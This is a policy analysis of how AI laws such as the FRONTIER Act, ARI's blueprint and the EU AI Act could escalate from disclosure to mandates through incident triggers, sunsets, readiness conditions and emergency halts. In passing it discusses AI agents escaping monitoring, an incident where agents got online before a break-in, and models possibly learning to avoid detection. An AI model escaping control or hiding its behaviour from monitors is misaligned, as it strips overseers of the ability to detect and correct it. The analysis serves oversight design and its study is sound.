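A trigger would give developers the same reason to avoid incident reports as to avoid alarming test results. Suppose reporting an incident leads to a halt that costs the developer $200 million, and the halt also applies if someone else reveals the incident. If the chance of discovery is 30%, hiding the incident has a lower expected cost than reporting it unless the penalty for concealment exceeds about $467 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so the developer would have to hide the incident for well over a year before the penalty reached that level.

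If the chance of discovery is 70%, a penalty of about $86 million is enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. If the report leads to an examination that costs $10 million, instead of a halt, about $23 million is enough even at the lower chance of discovery. So a law can make honest reporting worthwhile by starting with a cheap duty and by making concealment harder, and both probably work better than very large fines. Whistleblower protection would make concealment harder, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced contains none.

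Fines for concealing incidents don't affect a developer that never monitors for them. Suppose one company monitors 90% of its agents' work and has 10 escapes, while another monitors 20% and has 30 escapes. On average, the first would find and report nine, and the second would find and report six. A trigger set at eight reports would punish only the safer company. The law would therefore have to require a minimum level of monitoring and treat a failure to monitor as seriously as an escape.

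Aviation has dealt with part of this problem by protecting people who report. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, pilots and other staff can report their own mistakes in confidence, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations if they report them promptly. The FAA can promise to leave a pilot's licence alone, but a regulator cannot promise to ignore a danger that an AI developer reports, so the developer still risks the release of its product. Individual engineers are in a position closer to that of pilots, so a similar promise might work for them.

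The railways have a comparable scheme for close calls. *House members introduce rail safety bill* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in 2026 would require every large freight railroad and Amtrak to enrol, rather than leaving the choice to the companies.

Aviation also shows that a regulator can have plentiful reports and still fail to act on them. Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA's safety management system* describes a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, about the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA had failed to act on safety data showing more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aircraft at the airport involved over the preceding three years, or about 14 a day.

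Congress has responded with the ALERT Act, and the version before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in April includes a section on reporting close encounters and analysing the data. But WTOP News' *Revised House aviation safety bill wins NTSB support* (2026) reports that most of the victims' families wanted strict statutory deadlines before they would endorse the bill. They argued that administrative discretion and multi-step rulemaking create "opportunities for delay that cost lives". The same argument applies to a law that requires an official to review reports but never to act on them.

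ARI's blueprint responds to the incentive problem with a rule that no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone, and with protection for developers that correct their own errors in good faith. The no-penalty rule is written for filings on the automation of AI research, so a legislature would have to extend it expressly to incident reports. Even then, a developer may see little difference between a penalty and a costly mandate triggered by its own report. The rule works best if an incident triggers the same mandate no matter who reveals it, so that the developer gains nothing by waiting for someone else to report first.

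The other response is a for-cause examination, held outside the normal schedule when something raises a concern. Under the blueprint, either an incident report or a whistleblower can prompt one. This provides the assessment that SB 53 lacks and burdens a developer much less than a halt. Examiners who find an imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the developer's framework addresses must report it immediately, and the government can use that finding to support an emergency order. But a report does not have to prompt an examination, so an unwilling regulator could ignore the reports. Requiring an examination within a set time after a report would make the trigger self-executing with a fairly low added burden.

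### A simulated regulator

Nobody has tried such a law on AI companies yet, so researchers have begun to simulate them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, an organization that publishes benchmarks, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds. Depending on the mode, either language models or fixed rules make the institutions' strategic decisions. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and spending on safety makes incidents less likely. The regulator cannot see how capable the developers' models are. It responds to each month's incidents with escalating interventions, with a cooling-off period between them.

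The study's main result is that keeping test questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the regulator's ladder made AI safer, and they describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions.

Their assumptions are still useful for showing how much a trigger's severity level affects how often it is met. Under them, 50% of incidents are minor, 31% moderate, 12% major and 7% critical. If a developer has five independent incidents in a year, the chance that at least one is critical is about 30%, compared with 65% for major or worse and 97% for moderate or worse. A trigger set at the critical level would therefore not be met in most years, even for a developer with five incidents a year.

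The simulation cannot test the incentive problem because every incident reaches the regulator, the media and consumers at once, so developers cannot hide any. A later version could let developers decide how closely to monitor their models and what to report, then compare a ladder based on the number of reports with one that also penalizes poor monitoring. This might show that an apparently sensible rule leads to concealment under plausible conditions, but not how often real companies would conceal incidents, since that depends on people, lawyers and fines that the simulation only imitates.

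### When a near miss gives enough warning

The main objection to an incident trigger is that it acts only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe. An incident trigger that counts near misses can act in time if harmless failures tend to precede serious ones with the same cause, if someone notices the harmless ones, and if the duty takes effect before the next failure. The Hugging Face case met the first two conditions, since agents first got online 46 days before the break-in and staff noticed at around the same time. A slow law would not have met the third, because the break-in began only four days after testing restarted.

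Incident triggers work much less well for biological weapons. An attacker would do most of the work out of sight, and the developer might see only a few conversations that resembled a student's questions. A blocked request could count as a near miss, but a developer may block thousands of them, nearly all from people who pose no danger. The first clear incident could be an outbreak, so a legislature would have to rely mainly on capability tests, despite their weaknesses, and on safeguards that apply before any incident.

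Near misses may also become less informative over time because, as with cheating on tests, a fall in reports could mean that models have only learned to avoid detection. If reported escapes fell from 40 a year to two, a regulator should not relax a mandate on that basis alone. It would first need outside testers to stage an escape and check whether the developer's monitoring could still catch it.

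## Triggers based on dates, reviews, sunsets and readiness to comply

Capability and incident triggers can fail because they depend on somebody running a test or filing a report. A date-based trigger needs neither, but it applies whether or not AI has become more dangerous. Legislators use dates in three ways. A delayed start brings a duty into force some time after the law passes, a review clause requires someone to re-examine the law by a set day, and a sunset clause ends all or part of the law unless the legislature renews it. A fourth device, the readiness condition, delays a duty until developers are able to comply. Whether any of these helps a law escalate from disclosure to mandates depends mostly on what happens if nobody acts.

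### Delayed starts

Under Illinois's Senate Bill 315, annual outside audits begin in 2028 unless the legislature changes the law. This puts the burden of winning a vote on opponents of audits, rather than on supporters as in California. The delay also gives auditors time to hire staff and developers time to organize their records. However, the law has no provision for starting audits earlier, even if an AI agent shuts down a hospital network in early 2027. The legislature could have addressed this by requiring audits from 2028 or 90 days after a serious incident, whichever came first.

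The European Union's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine providers was delayed until 2 August 2026, when it began without another vote. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A year without enforcement weakens a disclosure duty less than a requirement to halt. A company that expects fines next year will probably start writing its documentation now, but a company with a dangerous and profitable model could ignore a halt and sell the model for the whole year.

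The FRONTIER Act has several start dates, and some of them depend on an official. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has 180 days to write the main rules and set up the reporting system, but the bill attaches no consequence to a missed deadline. If the Under Secretary did nothing at all, the duties would fare very differently:

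| Duty | When it starts | If the Under Secretary does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One year after enactment | It starts, but developers have only the act's own list of contents to follow |
| Compliance audit | One year after enactment | It starts, because the auditor needs no licence |
| Registration | One year after enactment, on a form that the Under Secretary prescribes | Read literally, large developers may not operate a frontier model, since they cannot file |
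| Incident reports | No separate date, but developers report through a system that the Under Secretary sets up | Developers can argue that they have nowhere to report |
| Assessment by an IVO | One year after the first IVO with capacity gets a licence | It never starts |
| Lawsuits by state attorneys general | After they opt in under federal rules, which the Under Secretary "may" write | Developers can argue that no state is able to opt in |

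The result for registration is probably an accident, and a court would be reluctant to shut down an industry because an official had not designed a form. But it gives developers a reason to press the Under Secretary to act, because inaction would hurt them. They have no such reason with incident reports, since they would benefit from inaction. Congress could fix the incident-reporting clause by requiring developers to report by letter until the system exists.

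### Reviews that may change nothing

A review clause is easy to pass because it commits nobody to a result. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and update them as the Under Secretary considers necessary or appropriate. It also requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs, including how many have licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others from entering. The duty to retain an IVO would not begin even if the GAO reported five years in a row that nobody had obtained a licence.

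The June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, contained a broader review. It would have required the director of CAISI to report to Congress every year from January 2028 on gaps in the center's legal authority and on whether the definitions of covered models and developers needed updating (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The July bill keeps an annual report on incidents but drops the reporting on legal authority and definitions. It adds the review of coverage thresholds, which can only raise them.

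ARI would give its reviews more force. Its regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as compute became a worse guide to capability. The regulator could add areas of risk to the five in the statute but could not remove any of those five, so even a poor review could not drop cyberattacks or loss of control from the law.

### One date with three defaults

Suppose Congress requires five developers to undergo yearly audits but exempts models they use only internally. Congress is unsure about both decisions, so it sets 1 January 2030 as the date to revisit them. The drafters could write this clause in three ways, and Congress could then fail to agree on anything.

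| What the clause provides | If Congress passes nothing | Who needs the votes for a new law |
|---|---|---|
| The audit duty ends on 1 January 2030 | No audits | Supporters of audits |
| The exemption ends on 1 January 2030 | Audits cover internal models too | Opponents of wider audits |
| The Secretary of Commerce reports by 1 January 2030 | Audits continue and internal models stay exempt | Anyone who wants a change |

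Because 41 senators can usually block a bill, a minority can often secure the clause's default result. Under the first version, 41 opponents could end the audits by blocking a bill to renew them. Under the second, 41 supporters could extend the audits to internal models by blocking a bill to stop the extension. Suppose the danger from AI is the same under all three versions, and each side has a 25% chance of passing a bill when it needs one. The audits then have a 25% chance of surviving under the first version. The wider audits have a 75% chance of taking effect under the second and a 25% chance under the third, where supporters must pass a bill.

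Only the second version is an escalating design. Its trigger is crude, since internal models might turn out to be harmless by 2030, but Congress could then extend the exemption. Opponents of the wider audits would have to show that the audits were unnecessary, rather than just keep Congress from voting.

### The case for temporary law

Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislatures should by default prefer temporary statutes when they respond to newly recognized risks. Legislatures know least about such a risk when they first act, and an expiry date makes them reconsider the law once they have learned more. Opponents who would fight a permanent law may also accept one that lasts a few years. But supporters then have to win again at every renewal, and companies may put off spending on compliance if they expect the law to lapse.

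In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws. An experimental law applies a rule to part of the population for a limited time so the legislature can see how well it works. Critics object that both devices make the law less certain and that experiments treat similar people differently. Ranchordás thinks legislators can often meet these objections, for instance by announcing the end date and the method of evaluation in advance.

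A real experiment would be difficult with frontier developers because there are so few of them. If Congress audited three companies and left two alone, it could not tell whether a difference in their safety records came from the audits or from other differences between the companies. One of the unaudited companies might also build the most dangerous model. Congress could instead require outside examination for cyber risks first and biological risks two years later, which would at least show how long an examination takes and what it costs.

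Sunsets have a further weakness when a law is meant to prevent rare disasters. If the law works, no disaster occurs, and legislators may conclude that they no longer need it. If a catastrophe had a 2% chance of occurring each year without the law, there would still be an 83% chance of nine years without one. Congress would therefore learn very little from nine such years about whether to renew the law. Reviews before a sunset need to measure smaller effects, such as how many security flaws examiners found and developers then fixed.

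### Sunsets in the federal proposals

The June draft's preemption of state laws on AI development would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The federal duties to publish frameworks and undergo IVO audits would also have ended after three years unless Congress reauthorized them, as would CAISI's statutory basis.

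If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, large developers would have needed an IVO by 1 January 2028 and an audit every six months after that. They would have gone through four rounds before these requirements lapsed on 1 January 2030, the day the fifth was due. The draft also required them to keep unredacted audit reports for five years, but the section containing this duty would have lapsed after three years. A developer could then have argued that it was free to delete even its latest report.

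On the day of the lapse, states would have regained their power to regulate and the federal duties would have ended. That prospect would have given both developers that wanted a single national rule and legislators who wanted audits a reason to bargain over renewal. A deal would have been less likely if developers had expected the states to regulate little.

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the July bill as part of the same broader framework. Yet the bill keeps neither sunset, so the federal duties and the preemption would both continue until Congress repealed them. This keeps the audits from lapsing if Congress cannot agree to renew them, but it also removes the pressure to revisit the limits on state law.

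The start dates create another gap. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the preemption clause is aimed at statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause has no delayed start, so it would apply from enactment, while the federal duty to have a safety framework would begin a year later. If courts read the clause as the summary does, a developer could spend that year without any legal duty to have a framework. Congress could close the gap by starting the preemption on the same day as the federal duty. If it also made only the preemption temporary, stricter state rules could return unless Congress renewed the preemption, while the federal rules would remain.

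The law proposed in ARI's blueprint would lapse after nine years. Reviews of its functions would take place at different times in the later years, and the GAO would review each function before the law lapsed. Any nine-year period includes at least two presidential elections, so the law would not have to come up for renewal under the president who signed it. But a single sunset covers the whole law. If the reviews found that the emergency power worked well and the quarterly filings did not, both would still lapse unless Congress renewed them. Separate end dates would let Congress drop the filings without putting the emergency power at risk.

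The sunset would also end the blueprint's rule against reducing the margin of safety and the government's supposedly permanent capacity to examine developers. State law would survive. Under ARI's plan, complying with a federal rule satisfies a state requirement only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well, so once the federal rules expired, developers would again have to meet the state requirements directly. The level of protection would then depend on what the states had enacted.

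The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a sunset too, although it is supposed to lead to a permanent system. Testing would be compulsory for developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds that Congress would receive a plan for a permanent framework within 360 days and updates at least once a year. The program would run for up to seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress could therefore receive the plan and about six updates, vote on none of them, and let the testing end. The bill would be safer if testing continued until Congress had adopted or rejected a permanent framework.

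### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

Readiness conditions address a different worry, that a law may require something nobody can yet do at a reasonable price. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes an automatability trigger, under which a rule takes effect only when AI tools can do most of the work of complying with it. The two lawyers place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a way to reduce that disagreement.

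They expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running safety tests, writing transparency reports and watching for incidents. The same level of safety would then cost less. A legislature could impose a rule today and hope that its cost falls. This happened with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, which cost much less than first estimated because renewable energy became cheaper. An automatability trigger removes the risk that costs stay high by delaying the rule until they have fallen.

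The sample clause in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* belongs to an imaginary law against exporting the weights of dangerous models without permission. A model would be covered if its training used more than $10 million of compute and it gave substantial help to people without advanced training in synthetic biology. It would have to raise their chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost, compared with what they could do with the internet alone. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify covered models and met these conditions:

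- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of models that the law does not cover, and misses no more than 1% of those it does.
- Every firm subject to the law can use it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily read and check.

The numbers are placeholders, but error rates like these could make such a condition hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of covered models, a laboratory would have to test it on about 300 models already known to be covered and find no misses. There may not be 300 such models, and establishing that even one is covered could require a long trial with human volunteers. An honest Secretary might therefore never be able to make the finding. Testing many altered copies of the same few models would not solve the shortage, because the tool could make the same mistake on all of them.

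A 1% error rate can also produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 models are covered, the tool flags about 10 of those and about 10 of the other 990. About half its warnings are therefore wrong, which is why the summary for a human reviewer matters.

The clause leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion" and sets no final date. There might also be only one company able to build the tool, and that company might itself be a developer that the law would cover. If it charged $10,001 per model, the law would not take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidies, shared datasets and early access to restricted models for firms that build compliance tools. These measures would make a monopoly less likely, and the trigger itself would create demand for such tools.

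The main advantage of automatability triggers over coverage thresholds is that the price cap protects every firm. A threshold of $1 billion in spending restricts a rule to rich companies but doesn't limit what the rule costs them. An automatability trigger limits the cost itself, so a legislature could apply the rule to smaller firms as well. That would help it cover cheap but dangerous models, which the FRONTIER Act's size tiers miss.

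But automation will never make some duties cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that AI agents cannot guard a data center and that some testing needs people. They also give the example of a rule requiring developers to wait six months before distributing a model's weights. No tool can shorten that wait, so a readiness trigger based on automation could not be used for a halt.

The larger problem is that this trigger depends only on the cost of a mandate, not on the danger. In the earlier worked example, the mandate lost 5 a year when the probability of danger was 5%. If automation cut its cost from 10 to 2, it would gain 3 a year, and it would be right to start it even though AI had become no more dangerous. But if the probability rose to 40% before the cost fell, the trigger would delay a mandate worth 30 a year. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the rule may come too late if dangerous capabilities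 arrive before the tools do, and that the choice depends on how a legislature weighs acting too late against acting too early. But a legislature could combine two conditions, starting the duty when the tools are cheap enough or when a capability test finds the danger, whichever happens first.

### Waiting for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act's clause on IVOs is also a readiness condition, probably meant to fix a problem in the June draft. That draft required every large developer to retain a licensed IVO within one year of enactment. If the government had licensed none by then, developers would have had no way to comply and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. Under the July bill, the duty does not apply until the first IVO is licensed.

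This condition measures readiness badly because one small firm able to take one client would start the one-year period. If five very large developers needed an assessment a year later and no other IVO had appeared, four of them could not comply. A better condition would require enough capacity for every developer in the tier, but it would be harder to meet, so the duty might take effect even later.

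ARI's blueprint avoids the choice by letting readiness decide who examines a developer, while the examinations themselves start at once. It divides the work into three phases:

| Phase | Who checks that a developer follows its framework |
|---|---|
| One | The government |
| Two | The government and an IVO that the developer selects |
| Three | An IVO that the developer selects and another that the government assigns |

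Each area of risk moves through the phases separately, because the regulator has to certify that there are enough accredited IVOs in that area. Cyber risk could reach phase three while biological risk stayed in phase one. Even in phase three, the government would carry out some examinations in every area, to keep its staff in practice and to compare its findings with those of the IVOs. It would also always judge for itself whether a framework is adequate.

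If nobody certifies anything, the government keeps examining every developer. An official who wants to weaken the law gains nothing by refusing to act and would have to certify too early instead. ARI wants fixed criteria to prevent premature certification but does not supply them. The approach also requires money and skilled staff from the first day. ARI doubts that government could continuously examine every developer as their number grows, which is the main reason it would bring in private verifiers.

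### How Europe replaced a readiness condition with dates

The EU considered a readiness condition for another part of its AI Act, the duties on high-risk systems. These duties cover AI used for purposes such as hiring and judging credit, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. They were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the first group and a year later for the products. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and several countries were late in naming enforcement authorities.

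In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to its own decision that adequate standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The duties would begin six months after the decision for the first group and twelve months after it for the products. If the Commission made no decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the products.

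The European Parliament and the Council of member states preferred fixed dates, mainly for legal certainty. The final law dropped the readiness condition and kept the two outer dates. A company now knows when its duties begin without waiting for a Commission decision. But the duties can no longer start earlier. If the Commission had found the standards adequate on 1 October 2026, the first group's duties would have begun on 1 April 2027, eight months before they now will.

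The Commission could only bring the duties forward from the final dates, which limited how much delay the proposal allowed. The more serious delay came from moving the dates themselves. Legislators postponed the first group's original fixed date by 16 months when the standards were not ready. A fixed date can work like a readiness condition if everyone expects the legislature to move it whenever companies are unprepared.

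### Who gains when nobody is ready

The strongest argument against readiness conditions is that companies often help decide when they are ready. They send experts to the committees that write technical standards, and they hold most of the information that regulators need to design tests. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised a version of this concern in its markup of OpenAI's proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It pointed out that the proposal relied on methods that do not yet exist for measuring loss of control and other dangers, and left CAISI to develop those methods later with the companies it would be measuring.

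The institute compared this with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires companies to report serious cyberattacks only once a federal agency's final rule takes effect. Four years after Congress passed the act, the government had still not settled which incidents companies would have to report. Companies may not have caused the delay, since incidents are difficult to define. But when a duty can't take effect until its terms are defined, those who would have to comply have little reason to hurry.

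A final date limits how much a developer can gain by delaying a standard. Suppose a duty costs a developer $20 million a year with a clear standard and $35 million without one, because the developer then has to work out for itself what the law requires. If the duty begins only when the standard is ready, each year of delay saves the developer $20 million. Now suppose the standard could be ready after one year, but the duty begins after two even if it isn't. Delaying the standard through the second year saves the developer $20 million, but each further year without it costs an extra $15 million.

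A final date works only if developers believe it will hold. If they expect the legislature to postpone it, as the EU did, they can gamble on another delay. The legislature will find it easier to refuse a delay if developers can comply even when the standards or private verifiers aren't ready by then, so the law needs to specify a substitute for them in advance.

For the FRONTIER Act, Congress could start the IVO assessments one year after licensed IVOs have enough capacity to assess every very large developer, or three years after enactment, whichever comes first. If there were still too few IVOs after three years, the Under Secretary would carry out the remaining assessments and charge the developers for them. Developers that preferred a private assessor would then want the government to license more IVOs. The fees would have to go directly to the examiners, because otherwise an administration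 or Congress that opposed the assessments could stop them by not funding the office.

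## Who decides that a trigger is met, and what follows

Unlike a trigger date, which anyone can check, a trigger based on a model becoming too dangerous requires judgement, and someone has to make that judgement formally before the mandate can begin. An otherwise careful law can easily fail at this step, called the determination, because the person responsible may have reasons to avoid deciding and the law may treat a failure to decide as permission.

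### The possible deciders

Congress can decide when a trigger is met by tying a duty to a plain fact, such as a date or a figure in a company's accounts, but someone still has to apply the rule. If developers must publish a safety framework once they have spent $1 billion, a developer that has spent $1.02 billion but calculates $980 million will not publish one until the government notices and sues. Because danger is not a plain fact, a statute can only name an event that stands in for it, such as a laboratory filing a positive test result, and the laboratory then in effect decides whether the trigger is met.

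The developer knows the most about whether a trigger has been met and usually knows first, but it loses money if it finds that one has. OpenAI accepted that loss with Astra, but lawmakers cannot count on every developer to do the same.

A licensed verifier still has something to lose from bad news, though less than the developer does. Under the FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives, each very large developer would choose its own licensed verifier (IVO). The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models the IVO had verified lacked adequate risk mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The bill would shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

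Suppose an IVO would lose a $60 million contract if it reported an imminent catastrophic risk, and a $200 million licence if it kept quiet and the danger proved real. It would expect to lose less by keeping quiet unless it thought the danger was more than 30% likely to be real. If the government assigned the IVO and the developer could not dismiss it, reporting would no longer lose it the $60 million contract, which would remove most of its reason to keep quiet.

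An agency can use classified information and compel answers, and it doesn't depend on the developer for income. But it may lack staff, or its political superiors may not want it to find that a trigger has been met. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions section. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill provides no term of office or protection against dismissal, so the administration could quickly remove an Under Secretary whose findings embarrassed it.

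A court is harder to pressure, but it can't act until someone brings a case, so it is better at limiting an order than at starting one. Under Anthropic's earlier draft bill, a judge could have refused a bad request for a halt, but nobody could have acted if the Department of Commerce never made a request.

Drafters can reduce the damage from one failure by giving several people the power to act. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office argued in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that state attorneys general would share enforcement under the June draft, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The July bill keeps this arrangement for civil penalties, but only the Secretary can issue an emergency order, so the argument does not hold for the most serious cases.

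Employees cannot easily fill the gap. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An engineer could report a critical safety incident through the public channel, but would have no official place to report that the developer had misled its IVO.

### Burden of proof and the effect of silence

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests leave a 40% chance that a model could help cause mass casualties. If the government must show that the danger is more likely than not, the model stays on sale. It also stays on sale if the developer must show that safety is more likely than not, since the chance that the model is safe is 60%. The developer would fail if it had to show safety with, say, 95% confidence.

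Shifting the burden of proof without raising the standard of proof changes the outcome only when there is very little evidence or the evidence is evenly balanced. Those cases still matter, since little evidence exists about any new model. But a rule that demands 95% confidence that a model is safe could keep a harmless one off the market for years if nobody knows how to test for the danger.

The law also needs a rule for what happens if the body responsible for a decision doesn't make one. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the federal testing unit, before public release. CAISI could recommend mitigations but could not block the release. If it missed its statutory deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise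 and capacity.

If CAISI could complete ten evaluations a year and developers submitted fifteen models, five would be released without an evaluation. A developer that feared a bad result could submit its model when CAISI was busiest. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out in her markup of the blueprint that the requirement binds least when CAISI has the least capacity. She suggests funding CAISI in line with its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension would help little without the funding, since an overloaded office would miss the second deadline too.

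OpenAI's default is defensible because, if silence blocked a release, an administration could stop a company it disliked by never finishing the evaluation, and it would have no decision to defend in court. A law could avoid both extremes by imposing a lighter restriction when CAISI misses its deadline. For example, the developer could release the model to a limited number of monitored customers until the evaluation arrived. The developer would then lose some sales but could still release the product, and the public would not bear the full risk of an untested release.

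### The FRONTIER Act's route to a halt

The bill's emergency procedure is the most detailed process for reaching a halt in any current federal text. Only very large developers need an IVO, so the procedure begins with a referral only for them. The Secretary can also act against smaller frontier developers, but nobody has a duty to refer them.

| Step | Time limit | Where discretion enters | If nobody acts |
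|---|---|---|---|
| IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | None | What counts as imminent, and when a suspicion becomes a conclusion | No referral |
| IVO refers the matter to the Secretary | 72 hours after that conclusion | None | The IVO may lose its licence |
| Secretary issues a provisional order | None | Whether to act, how much to restrict, and whether there is time to warn the developer | The model stays in use |
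| Secretary holds a hearing, if the developer applies within 10 days | Decision within 30 days of the application | Whether the evidence is "adequate" | No final order can follow, and the provisional order lapses |
| Secretary issues a final order | While the provisional order is in force, at most 45 days | Whether to make the full written finding and whether to act on it | The restriction ends |
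| Secretary renews the final order | Within 90 days | Whether current facts support a fresh finding | The restriction ends |
| Secretary answers a request to rescind | 14 days | Whether the developer has met criteria that the Secretary wrote | The order continues until it expires |

Suppose an IVO reaches its conclusion on 20 February and refers the matter by 23 February. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it makes the request on the last day, the hearing decision is due by 10 April and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. An earlier request can end the provisional order sooner, because the order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the Secretary issues a final order on 12 April, it runs until 11 July.

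The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to issue a provisional order, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to that finding, the order also requires a technical assessment that applies them. This could improve the evidence, but it also gives a cautious Secretary a reason not to publish any methods, to avoid having to do the assessment.

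Under the two-stage design, the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and may not issue a second provisional order for substantially the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. So if the department missed the hearing deadline, the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary could not reimpose the restriction on the same evidence even if everyone agreed that the model was still dangerous. The same would happen if the Secretary forgot to renew a final order.

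If the department has an 80% chance of making each decision in time, independently of the others, it has about a 51% chance of issuing a provisional order, a final order and one renewal without letting the restriction lapse. To keep a model out of use for two years, the Secretary would have to renew the final order seven times. Congress could fix this problem by letting the Secretary reimpose a lapsed order once on the same facts, with a judge's approval.

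The conditions for lifting an order are stronger than the conditions for issuing one. Each order must state the criteria for rescinding it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer meets those criteria, or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill places the burden of proof on the Secretary at the first hearing, but does not specify who bears it when a developer applies for rescission. A developer whose model might still be dangerous could therefore lose its application but win three weeks later, when the Secretary must make a fresh finding to renew the order.

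Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, so a developer could be unable to do business with that model for up to 45 days without a judge looking at the evidence. Once a final order was challenged, the federal district court in Washington would have ten days to set a schedule. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it, and the court could set it aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

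None of this helps someone who thinks the Secretary should have acted. The bill does not require the Secretary to give written reasons for ignoring a referral, and the reports to Congress cover orders but not refusals to issue them. State attorneys general who opt in would receive copies of referrals and could sue a developer for breaking its reporting duties. They could not sue to stop a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, since posing that risk is not in itself a violation.

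The procedure would also bind the president. According to the section-by-section summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed another way. This would limit informal intervention like that of summer 2026, although an administration could still use export controls and argue that its concern was foreign access. If the Secretary refused to act, no other department could step in on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

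### Faster judges, lower thresholds

ARI would involve a judge much sooner. Under its blueprint, a senior official can issue an emergency order that requires specific mitigations or withdraws a model already in use. The order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government petitions a court to extend it. If the government does, the order stays in force during an expedited review, but lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court needs substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

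Substantial evidence is a fairly modest standard in American administrative law, roughly the evidence that a reasonable person might accept as enough. The practical difficulty is the short deadline. If an official halted a model on a Friday evening, government lawyers would have until Monday evening to prepare a petition, perhaps with classified evidence that only a few of them could read. The deadline protects developers from arbitrary halts, but it could also discourage an official from acting on a serious warning that would take two weeks to document. A ten-day deadline for the petition, with a judge able to suspend the order in the meantime, might be a better balance.

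The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to a different department, Homeland Security. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill by Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Developers would have to keep the technical means to stop their models, and the department could order them to use those means after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the maximum civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

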